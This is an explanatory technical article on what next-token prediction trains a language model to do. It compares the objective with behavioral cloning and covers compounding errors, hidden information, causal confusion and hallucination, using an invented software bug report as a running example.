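# Predicting the process that produces a text versus imitating its author

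## What next-token training asks for, and who produced which words

A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a document, assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers build current models from neural networks and set their parameters by training the networks on an enormous collection of documents, called the corpus. At each position in a document, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece of text that actually came next. Today's chat assistants all start from a network trained this way.

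People often describe a model trained to predict the next token as an imitation of human writers, which is roughly right because humans wrote much of the corpus. But a document usually contains more than its author's words. It may include quotations from other people, program output, instrument readings, a website's standard header, or an editor's correction. Training treats all of this text alike. How far predicting documents amounts to imitating their authors depends on how one interprets this other material.

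### Tokens, prefixes and log loss

A model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside machine learning, gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The prefix is the tokens in a document that come before the one the model is predicting. At each position, the model uses the prefix to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1.

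The training penalty at that position is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the prefix "The food was" as an example. Suppose a model gives "delicious" probability 1/2, "expensive" 1/4 and "bland" 1/8, and spreads the last 1/8 over the rest of its vocabulary. If "bland" comes next, the loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The loss would have been 1 bit for "delicious" and 10 bits for a token with probability 1/1024. It is zero for a token given probability 1 and infinite for a token given probability 0, so a model should not give probability 0 to any token that might occur. Many programs use natural logarithms instead and report the loss in nats, where 3 bits is about 2.08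 nats.

The loss at each position is usually calculated only from the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the document. That token is then added to the prefix for the next position, even if the model gave another token a higher probability. Barolo describes the loss as comparing a token sampled from the model with the correct one, but the usual calculation involves no sampling.

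### What the lowest possible loss requires

A few lines of algebra are enough to work out exactly which model would have the lowest loss. The document process is everything that determines which tokens appear in a document: the writer, the people the writer quotes, programs, site templates, editors, and the developers who select documents for the corpus. P(x) is the probability that this process produces the document x, and Q(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x.

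Q(x) is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the losses at all the positions of x add up to −log₂ Q(x). Adding and subtracting log₂ P(x) splits that total in two:

−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ P(x) + log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Averaging both sides over the documents that the process yields gives

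expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the document process, the average number of bits needed to encode a document even when P is known. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode events from P with a scheme designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training can change Q but not H(P), so it can reduce only the divergence.

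In the restaurant example, suppose the real frequencies after "The food was" are 1/2 for "delicious", 1/4 for "expensive" and 1/4 for "bland". The entropy at this position is then 1.5 bits. The model above, which gave "bland" only 1/8, has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, and the extra quarter of a bit is its divergence from the real frequencies. A model that puts 0.98 on "delicious", the most common continuation, and 0.01 on each of the other two has an expected loss of about 3.34 bits, far worse than the 1.5 bits of a model that matches the frequencies.

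So the best possible model reproduces the conditional frequencies of documents. If half the documents with a given prefix continue in one way, the model gives that continuation probability 1/2. Whether the food was in fact bland matters only through its effect on what people write. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the identity for whole strings. Saunshi and colleagues work position by position, and add that the true conditional distribution is the unique minimizer for every prefix that occurs in the corpus distribution. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions after prefixes that never occur.

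The same decomposition applies to sequences that no one wrote. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) uses it for sequences that describe jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions, and calls the entropy term the irreducible loss. Next-token prediction works on these sequences for the same reason it works on novels, which is some reason to be careful about interpreting the objective as imitation of a person.

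The identity gives the target of training, which real models only approach. Saunshi and colleagues name imperfect optimization, finite data and the limits of what the network can express as obstacles. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) divides a trained model's divergence into an optimization error and the smallest divergence that its class of models can reach. The word "frequencies" is also a problem because, as Corielli points out in *The Need for an External Observer* (2026), a corpus contains the sequences that occurred but not the probabilities behind them. Most long prefixes occur once, with one continuation, so the model has to generalize from similar ones.

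A base model is a language model that has had next-token training on a corpus and no further training. Companies train the assistants they deploy further. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning. Developers differ in the order and number of these stages, as the checkpoints compared in *Represented but misread* (2026) show, but nearly all developers start from a base model.

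### The loss has no field for the source

The log loss takes a prefix, the next token and a probability as inputs, but not who or what produced the token. It scores a word that an author spent an hour choosing the same way as a digit that a clock supplied, and adds both scores to the same total.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism about whole documents in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Language models, they write, "process all content as equivalent samples", whether a page about Apple's chief executive Tim Cook is a biography or a joke about his surname. They put each page's web address in front of its text during the first 90 percent of training and compute the loss only on the page itself. This is a simple case of a loss mask, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss while the model still reads them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters,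 trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Information about the source evidently helps, but it enters only as a few more tokens in the prefix. Each page also has only one address, so a forum's address covers both the user's complaint and the error log underneath it.

The prefix often reveals the source of the text through cues such as quotation marks, a username, or a timestamp at the start of a line. Training tends to make a model use these cues to the extent that they help it predict what follows, but training never supplies a label for the source.

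The corpora consist mostly of web pages, which come in many formats. Barolo reports that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, accounts for 85.3 percent of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. These include personal blogs and creative writing, which one would expect to have a single author, as well as comment sections, question-and-answer forums, transcripts of speech, legal notices and structured data. The labelling instructions assign each page only its most prominent format, so the categories don't show when a page mixes several.

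Software bug reports are a good example of a document process, and developers do train on them. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a language model for code, describes a training set that includes GitHub issues, the threads in which users of a software project report faults. The developers removed comments by bots, which were often long and full of logs. This step eliminated 17 percent of all events and left 14.7 percent of the issues empty. A log that a human user pasted into a comment gets past the bot filter, though a comment of more than 100 lines loses part of its middle. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), on the successor model, reports much the same treatment. This filtering is also part of the document process, since it changes which documents there are to predict.

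Separating the sources after the fact is laborious. *Labeling questions inside issue trackers* (2024), which needed only the users' prose, used more than 400 text patterns to remove logs, error messages, stack traces, command lines and similar text, and still reports some incorrect matches. One rule of thumb was that several consecutive lines with timestamps are probably a program's output. *LabelMate* (2026), which also classifies issue reports, had to remove instructions that a project's template inserts as hidden comments in the raw text. These comments don't appear on the web page, but a model trained on the raw text would have to predict them.

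### A bug report with four sources

Here is an invented report of this kind, with line numbers added. Tallybook is an imaginary accounting program.

```
 1  Tallybook Forum > Bug reports > Posted 14 March 2026, 09:41 UTC
 2  Exporting has become very slow since version 2.4.
 3  The same file used to take about two seconds.
 4  In another thread a maintainer wrote:
 5  > "The new exporter should be no slower than the old one."
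 6  That is not what I see. I ran this three times:
 7  $ tallybook export --time ledger.tb
 8  exported 48210 rows
 9  elapsed: 12.4 s
10  Run     Seconds
11  1       12.4
12  2       11.9
13  3       12.7
14  Mean    12.33
15  [Moderator edit, 11:05 UTC: version number added to first sentence]
```

The author is the person who put the document together and decided what to include, in this case the user with the slow export. The document's wording came from four sources.

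| Lines | Part | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site header with timestamp | Publisher |
| 2–4, 6 | Prose | Author |
| 5 | Quoted sentence | Other speaker (the maintainer) |
| 7 | Shell command | Author |
| 8–9 | Output of the command | Program or world |
| 10 | Column headings | Author |
| 11–14 | Three timings and their mean | Program or world |
| 15 | Edit note | Publisher (the moderator) |

An author token is one that the author chose. An environment token is one that a program, an instrument or an event produced and that the document only records. The author chose six of the fifteen lines, though this count is rough because several lines contain both kinds of token.

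The command in line 7 is the author's, for example, but the dollar sign in front of it comes from the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. The author typed the table, chose its layout, numbered the runs, and could have left it out, but could not change the second run's time of 11.9 seconds without lying. The author had even less choice about the mean, because the three timings add up to 37.0 and a third of that is 12.33. Only the number of decimals was open. In the header, the site's template fixed the wording and a server's clock supplied the time, so one could fairly call "09:41" an environment token inside the publisher's line.

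Line 2 reads as one sentence by one person, but according to line 15 a moderator added the version number. When a model working from left to right reaches "2.4", nothing in the prefix suggests a second writer.

The loss does not depend on who or what produced a token. If the model gives probability 1/8 to the token "slow" in line 2 and 1/8 to some token in the timing in line 12, each adds 3 bits to the total that training reduces. The same procedure, with the same weight, also fits the model to a maintainer's sentence, a server clock and a division by three, and anyone who says the model is learning to write like this user would have to explain why.

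Describing the model as imitating the author leaves unclear what it is doing on the other nine lines. The author decided to paste the program's output but did not choose the digits in it. It is also not obvious what it means to imitate an elapsed time, which makes it hard to say that the model imitates the user, then the maintainer, then the program. Behavioral cloning, the branch of machine learning that trains a learner to copy recorded actions, normally starts from a known demonstrator, the agent whose actions were recorded. On this page, a person fits that description for some lines, but line 14 is only the result of a calculation.

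## Next-token prediction written as behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning comes from the control of machines. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) cites self-driving research from 1988 as a classical application. To clone a driver, developers record a person at the wheel, pairing the observation at each moment, such as a camera image, with the action the driver took, such as a steering angle. They then train a network to predict the action from the observations, much as they would train one to predict a label from a photograph. The trained network is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training uses no measure of how good the driving was, and the network doesn't control a car until training is over.

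### Actions and observations in a recorded drive

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on up to o_H, a_H. The number of steps, H, is the horizon. Let hₜ be the history at step t, meaning all earlier observations and actions plus the current observation. The chain rule of probability then gives

p(trajectory) = p(o₁) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

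The policy terms, p(aₜ | hₜ), describe the driver. The environment terms, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), describe what the road, the car and the weather do next, and p(o₁) describes where the drive starts.

Now put a learner with parameters θ in the driver's place and write its policy as πθ. The log loss on the whole trajectory is

−log pθ(trajectory) = −Σₜ log πθ(aₜ | hₜ) − [log p(o₁) + Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)]

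The bracket doesn't depend on the policy's parameters θ, so developers can leave it out of training and don't need to know the environment's probabilities. Fitting whole trajectories is therefore the same as fitting the recorded actions.

Suppose policy A gives the driver's two recorded actions probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, while policy B gives them 1/4 and 1/4. A gust with probability 1/10 pushes the car sideways between the two actions. If the starting point is fixed, the trajectory has probability 1/80 under A and 1/160 under B. If the gust has probability 1/1000 instead, these become 1/8000 and 1/16000. The trajectory is twice as likely under A in both cases because the gust's probability cancels from the ratio. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same cancellation to compare policies in an unknown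 environment.

A cloned policy therefore learns how to steer, and it needs to model the wind only where that helps it predict the driver. But cloning works here only because a driving log, unlike a web page, records steering angles and camera images in separate columns, so the developers know which numbers to predict.

### Every token as an action

The standard way around this is to treat every token as an action. Rohatgi and colleagues set it out as a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of an agent acting step by step: a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state. For text, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. Appending involves no chance. Each environment term equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and what remains for a document x is

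p(x) = ∏ₜ π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The negative logarithm of this product is the log loss used to train language models. Next-token prediction is therefore exactly behavioral cloning in the formal sense, provided one accepts the meaning the reduction gives to "demonstrator".

| | Cloning a driver | Cloning the user who filed the bug report | Next-token prediction on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Camera images and actions so far | The page so far | The page so far |
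| Action | Steering angle | Prose and commands that the user typed | Every token |
| Environment | Road, car, weather | Program, clock, maintainer, moderator | Appending a token |
| Demonstrator | Driver | User | Document process |

Rohatgi and colleagues define the expert as the true distribution of the next token given the prefix. For a corpus of web pages, that is the document process. Nobody on the Tallybook forum has this policy, since a user's policy for complaining about slow exports doesn't cover the timestamp the server adds.

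Take lines 7 to 9 of the bug report, where the user runs the export command and the program prints a row count and an elapsed time of 12.4 seconds. With the user as the demonstrator, the probability of these lines has one policy term and one environment term:

p(lines 7–9 | lines 1–6) = p(command | lines 1–6) × p(output | lines 1–7)

Someone cloning the user would train on the command and treat the output as an observation that the policy reads before its next action. Next-token training fits both factors, so the environment term becomes part of the policy and depends on θ.

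This can change which model scores better. Suppose model A gives the command probability 1/16 and the output 1/1024, for a loss of 4 + 10 = 14 bits. Model B gives 1/64 to each, for a loss of 6 + 6 = 12 bits. Next-token training favors B, although A imitates the user better. A network with unlimited capacity and data could reach the lowest loss on both factors at once. In a limited network, fitting the program's output can use parameters that would otherwise help predict the user's words. Masking the loss on the output would restore the original division between the user's actions and the program's responses, if the developers can tell where the output begins and ends.

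### Errors that grow with length

Unlike an image classifier, a cloned policy affects what it sees next through its own actions. A policy trained on a careful driver, for example, may drift onto the verge and have no examples of how to get back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound as a result, with a bound on the lost performance that grows with the square of the number of steps.

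In the worst case, a policy never recovers from a mistake. If each step on the road earns one point, and the policy leaves the road for good with probability 0.001 per step, it loses about 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. If each mistake lost only one point, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight even for environments with three states, so in general no proof can remove its quadratic growth with the number of steps.

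For a language model, the drive is a rollout, which is text produced by repeatedly sampling a token from the model and appending it to the prefix. The points can be any score on the finished document. After an unlucky token, the model may face a prefix that the document process would almost never have produced, and low loss on the corpus only loosely limits what happens from there. The bound therefore limits how much worse generated documents can score than real ones. A garbled sentence and an impossible timing count as the same kind of event in the bound, because both depart from the expert's actions.

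Ross and Bagnell's remedy trains the policy over several episodes of interaction, in which control passes gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one. They tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner. For a web page, it is unclear who would play the expert. A developer could show the forum user a strange half-written report and ask how it should continue, and could rerun Tallybook to get real output. But the expert whose actions the corpus records is the whole process that produced the document, and there is no one to ask how that process would continue.

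### The guarantee for log loss

The analysis behind the quadratic rate scores each action as right or wrong. Foster and colleagues analyzed the log loss instead and found that the horizon can drop out. They assume that the set of policies Π that training searches contains the expert's policy, which they call realizability, and that the recorded trajectories are independent samples. For a finite set of candidates and n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

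D²(learned policy, expert) ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to whole trajectories. It is zero only when they give every trajectory the same probability. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 documents and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.0037, whether the documents have ten tokens or ten thousand. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that, for any score between 0 and 1 on finished documents, the average for documents the model generates can fall below the corpus average by at most D, in this case about 0.06.

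The bound can still depend on the horizon through the size of Π, because log |Π| grows with H if the policy needs separate parameters for every step. Transformers use the same parameters at every position, so Foster and colleagues expect them to avoid this. Their bound on lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but only as 1/√n when the expert's actions vary. A document process varies, so the slower rate applies, and halving the bound takes about four times as many documents. When every step can earn up to one point, learning from a varying expert can take a number of trajectories proportional to H², and interacting with the expert doesn't remove this in the worst case.

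Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. Longer horizons didn't make the clones noticeably worse on a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but they did on a small language task, closing a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which must be a more complex network to produce longer bracket strings. I expect ordinary text to behave more like the brackets than the walking robot, but the experiments don't settle that.

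The guarantee covers the distribution of documents, not who produced each token. Suppose two forums have exactly the same distribution of pages, but every timing on the first comes from the program, while users on the second make up timings that follow the same frequencies. The timing digits are environment tokens on the first forum and author tokens on the second, yet training would yield the same model with the same bound.

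### When no candidate matches the document process

Realizability, the assumption that the set of candidate policies contains the expert, is much stronger for text than for driving. For driving, the set only has to contain the driver, but for the bug report it has to contain the user, the maintainer, the server clock and whatever determines how long Tallybook takes to export a file. Rohatgi and colleagues study misspecification, where the set lacks the expert, and give the distribution of all text on the internet as an example of something a model of limited capacity may not represent.

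They compare the learned model with the best model in the set:

D²(learned, expert) ≤ C × D²(best available, expert) + an error that shrinks with more data

Ideally C would be a small constant. For log loss, it can grow in proportion to the document length H. In one of their constructions, the best available model has squared distance ε² from the expert, but training picks a model with squared distance of order ε²H, up to a ceiling. With ε² = 0.0001 and documents of 1,000 tokens, the trained model's squared distance is of order 0.1. C can be infinite if candidates may give probability zero to tokens that do occur.

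Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method whose loss adds up a penalty per token has a worst case in which C grows with H, and that more data doesn't help. The worst case is rather artificial, since it uses separate parameters for each position and the best model's error is only 2^−H, so it is weak evidence about how large C is for real language models. They also describe an estimator that compares whole sequences and keeps C constant, but it is impractical because it requires a nested optimization over products of H ratios.

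A distance measured over whole pages also doesn't show where the errors are. Two models could be equally far from the document process, one because it writes implausible complaints and the other because it prints implausible timings. That difference would matter a lot to anyone who wanted an imitation of the user.

### Tests that read the next few tokens

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, do not assume that any candidate matches the document process. They ask whether a small test, called a distinguisher, could tell the model's text from real text. The distinguisher reads a real prefix and the next k tokens, which come from either the model or the real document, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and on the real ones, taken over all positions in real documents.

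The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory. It compares the network of a given size that has the lowest next-token loss with the best network of a slightly larger size. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k per token, where k is the window length in tokens, then no test within a chosen limit on size and running time has an advantage above ε against the smaller network. For windows of ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. With a suitably random starting size, comparing two sizes is enough at least 90 percent of the time. The network's size has to grow with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, but not with the length of the documents.

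The proof uses a successful test to build a better model. Suppose a test with advantage α outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text. The model's loss falls by at least α²/4k per token if the probability of every k-token continuation on which the test outputs 1 is multiplied by e^(−α), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A somewhat larger network can carry out this calculation. So if a larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists, and developers can conclude this without knowing what the test would have been.

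The theorem doesn't fully describe practice. It assumes that training finds the best network of each size, and how many documents this takes is an open question. The network's running time may be exponential in k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some documents, such as a large number followed by its prime factors, where checking the factors is easy but finding them is believed to be intractable. Each test also starts from a real prefix, so the result doesn't cover a long rollout that has already gone wrong.

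On the bug report, a small test could check the mean of 12.33 against the three timings above it. But the advantage is an average over windows, so a test that outputs 1 on at most one window in a thousand can't have an advantage above 0.001. A model could get every mean wrong and still pass at ε = 0.1 if means are rare enough. No test that reads only the page can check whether the export took 12.4 seconds, or whether the user or the program supplied the number.

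### Failing on true prefixes and failing in generation

During training the model reads the true prefix, which is called teacher forcing, but during generation it reads its own output. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues and of Cao and Vempala assume a model that minimizes the loss over its class. Training may not find such a model, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics of next-token prediction often confuse this problem with compounding errors.

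Errors compound only during generation. If a model has a 0.01 chance of choosing a wrong token at each position, even when all the previous tokens are correct, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is just over 0.86. This calculation assumes a single correct answer, which fits a proof better than a forum post, where many different sentences would do. The model may still predict the next token well, and a separate program that checks its output and backtracks could recover the right answer.

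Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding task to show that training itself can fail. Several paths lead out from a central node. The prefix lists all the connections in random order, then names a start and a goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did about as well as picking a path at random, which is about 20 percent accuracy with five paths.

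Teacher forcing causes the failure. During training, the prefix contains the correct path so far, so a model can find the next node by looking up the connection that leads out of the last one. The models learned this shortcut, which works for every token except the first step away from the center, where the model has to look ahead to the goal. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the path written backwards improved the results greatly, because only one connection leads back from each node. The networks could therefore represent a solution, and the prefix contained everything needed to find it, unlike in cases where an author knew facts that the text leaves out.

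The same distinction helps diagnose a bad bug report. If a model's rollout contains three timings and a wrong mean, one can give the model the true lines 1 to 13 and check its prediction for line 14. A good prediction suggests that the error arose during generation, while a bad one shows that the model never learned to predict means, which more careful sampling won't fix.

### Cloning a universe

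Some AI alignment researchers accept that language models do behavioral cloning but say that training clones a universe rather than a single demonstrator. They think that even describing the model as imitating many people, with the prefix determining which one, leaves out most of what a good predictor learns.

The formulas support the claim about the demonstrator. In p(x) = ∏ₜ π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), a single policy π predicts every token, whether it comes from the user, the maintainer, the clock or the program. When developers clone a driver, the environment terms cancel, but next-token training fits them too.

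The word "universe" is harder to justify. Proponents hold that the learned rule can continue situations that no document describes. That may be true of particular models, but it doesn't follow from the objective, which doesn't constrain predictions after prefixes that never occur. The guarantees above also evaluate the model only on documents or prefixes that the document process produces.

Even on familiar prefixes, the learned terms differ from the environment's, because users choose which of the program's results to post. The environment term p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each result when someone runs the export, while the document term gives its probability on a page that shows the export. Suppose 1 run in 100 is slow, and users post 1 in 10 of their slow runs but only 1 in 1,000 of their normal ones. Posted slow runs then make up 0.001 of all runs, and posted normal runs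 0.00099. After a command with no other context, the model with the lowest loss would give a slow result a probability of about one half, although Tallybook is slow only 1 percent of the time.

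## Facts the author had and the prefix does not show

The user who filed the Tallybook report was reading the number off a screen when they typed 11.9 into the second row of the table, and they wrote from memory that the old version took about two seconds. A model that predicts these tokens has only the text before them. The screen reading and the memory are hidden circumstances, which are facts that influenced a token but that nobody could recover from the prefix. Other examples are what the author intended to write next and the internal state of a program that the page doesn't print.

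Hidden circumstances don't affect every token. The mean of 12.33 follows from the three timings above it, so the prefix determines it, even if a particular model can't do the division. Some prefixes determine the next token only through a calculation too long for any model, but that is a separate problem from missing facts.

### Three distributions

Corielli separates three probability distributions that people often treat as one. Write x for the next token and z for the hidden circumstances. The full conditional law gives the probability of the next token to someone who knows both the text and the circumstances:

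p_full(x | prefix, z)

The text-only marginal averages this law over all the circumstances that could lie behind the same prefix, weighted by how probable the prefix makes each of them:

p_marg(x | prefix) = Σ_z p_full(x | prefix, z) × p(z | prefix)

The model's own distribution, p_θ(x | prefix), is whatever the trained network outputs.

For the second timing in the table, the full law puts nearly all its probability on 11.9, because that was the time on the screen. The marginal spreads its probability over plausible timings near the 12.4 in the row above. If the marginal gives 11.9 a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, while someone looking at the screen would lose almost nothing. The marginal's conditional frequencies minimize the log loss, so training moves the model's distribution toward the marginal. The model reaches the full law only where the full law and the marginal are the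 same.

They coincide when the next token is independent of the hidden circumstances given the prefix. Corielli calls this condition sufficiency and writes it as

X ⊥ Z | prefix, or approximately I(X; Z | prefix) ≈ 0

The second expression is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the circumstances would reduce uncertainty about the next token. Whether the prefix is sufficient depends on the position in the text. It is sufficient for the mean in line 14 but not for the timing in line 12.

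Circumstances often leave traces in the text, so a longer prefix can help. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that each document has a hidden context, which the predictor has to estimate from the document's own tokens. In their example, some people go to a nearby bar, meet friends and order a drink. A predictor that reads only the last few words might predict a three-course menu, while one that still has "bar" in its prefix predicts beer or a cocktail. But the word "bar" doesn't reveal which drink they ordered, which an author who was there would know.

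Intentions have the same problem. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring him one. His workmates understand him because they share his situation, but a transcript contains only the word. Cheng and Cotterell split the uncertainty that an utterance U leaves about the intended meaning M into two terms, where C is the context that speaker and listener share:

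H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term is the ambiguity that remains even for the workmates, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. The paper then bounds how often any method could recover the meaning from the utterance alone. With nine possible meanings and 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, the bound is about 65 percent, however much text the method has trained on. The workmates' context includes the earlier conversation, so a model that reads the whole page can do better than this. A bound of the same form still applies, with the whole page in place of the utterance.

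### A coin that looks like a pattern

Corielli's example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and two possible sources. One source always alternates, and the other tosses a fair coin for every token. The predictor sees the tokens but not the source. Corielli lets the source change from one token to the next, but the source here stays fixed to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose both sources are equally likely beforehand and both choose the first token at random.

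The string 010101 contains five alternations. The alternating source produces them with probability 1, and the coin produces them with probability 1/32. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the string came from the alternating source is 1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33. The next token is certain to alternate under that source and has a 1/2 chance of alternating under the coin, so its overall probability of alternating is 32/33 + 1/2 × 1/33 = 65/66, about 0.985.

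| Alternations so far | Probability of the alternating source | Probability that the next token alternates | Entropy of the prediction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 0.985 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | 0.9995 | 0.006 |

If the source is the coin, the true entropy is 1 bit on every row. Corielli calls the difference the sufficiency gap. It is about 0.89 bits after five alternations and widens as the run continues.

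The predictor's probabilities are correct given this prefix. Among sequences that begin with five alternations, 32 in 33 come from the alternating source, and the next token alternates in 65 of 66. But on the sequences that come from the coin, its expected loss is about 3.03 bits, against 1 bit for someone who knows the source is the coin. Averaged over all sequences with this prefix, knowing the source would save only 0.083 bits, which is the conditional mutual information at this point. So a predictor can have a low average loss and still be confident and badly wrong in rare cases.

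### What capacity can't do and a retrieved fact can

A larger network could not distinguish the two sources from this prefix, because the prefix is 010101 in both cases and any function of it, however complicated, gives the same answer. More training data would only give a more exact estimate of how common the coin is. The best possible text-only predictor already gives 0.985.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, doesn't help either. At a temperature of 2, the 0.985 falls to about 0.89, still far from the correct 0.5 for the coin. If the source really alternates, the chance of a wrong token rises from 1.5 percent to 11 percent. Corielli proves that any temperature above 1 makes a wrong token more likely when the source alternates.

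New information does help. Corielli adds a signal that names the true source with probability γ. The signal could stand for a retrieved document, a tool's output or a human reviewer's note. If the signal names the coin after five alternations and is right 90 percent of the time, the alternating source still has probability 0.78, and the next alternation has probability 0.89. If the signal is right 99 percent of the time, these probabilities fall to 0.24 and 0.62. The coin becomes the more probable source only when γ exceeds 32/33, which is the probability of the alternating source given the text alone. The gap between the prediction and the coin's 0.5 closes completely only when the signal is never wrong.

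The model must also have learned to use the signal. If the user pastes the raw timing log above the table, a model that has seen many logs followed by tables can copy 11.9 from the log. A retrieved article on why exports are slow is on topic but does not make the second timing any less uncertain.

### Experts who see more than the learner

Researchers have studied the same problem in imitation learning. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns, while the recorded data contain only images. The horn is an unobserved confounder, a variable that is missing from the data and influences both the driver's action and how well the drive goes.

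Suppose the camera at a junction always records the same empty road. A horn sounds on one approach in ten, and the driver brakes exactly then. Given only the camera footage, the clone with the lowest log loss brakes with probability 0.1 on every approach. Over 100 approaches, the driver and the clone each brake about ten times, but the clone's braking doesn't depend on the horn, so the two coincide only about once.

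*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) judges a learner by its results, which must have the same distribution as the expert's in every causal model that fits what the developers know about the situation. If the expert and the learner can choose from the same policies, which requires that they have the same information, the expert's policy always meets this standard, and this justifies behavioral cloning. If their information differs, one has to check a causal diagram to find out whether any policy meets it. At the junction, a learner that braked on every approach would match the driver's record of avoiding collisions but would be a poor copy of the driver. The nearest equivalent for a text model is to write "I don't know".

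An expert can also lack information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes variables that only the expert observes from noise hidden from both expert and learner. On the forum, the user saw the elapsed times, but a background process might have slowed the computer without the user knowing or the page showing it. Knowing everything the user knew would not reveal that process.

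Cloning can also fail in the opposite case, when the learner sees everything the expert used plus something misleading. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions well but fails on the road. The same network trained with the dashboard masked attends to pedestrians instead and drives well.

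De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several control tasks, for instance as a small number drawn on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policies that saw the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points when they played. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in which access to the car's past positions improved prediction but nearly doubled collisions. They propose training a policy that can work from any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by asking the expert or by running the policy on different subsets.

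Some sentences in a document resemble the dashboard light in that they are effects of something the author did. On the forum, a user writes "I ran this three times" after running the export, and real timings usually follow. A model trained on such pages learns to follow the sentence with precise figures, and it does so even when it generates the sentence itself and nobody has run anything. Masking the sentence would not be enough here, because the runs that produced the user's timings are nowhere in the prefix, whereas the pedestrian was visible in the picture.

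### How often a calibrated model invents facts

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

The network can sometimes supply a fact that the prefix lacks. The prefix "Albert Einstein was born on" doesn't contain the date, but every page that mentions the date gives the same one, so the network can store it in its parameters during training. The user's second timing, by contrast, appears on only one page. Between these extremes are facts that some page records but the corpus rarely repeats, such as the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary.

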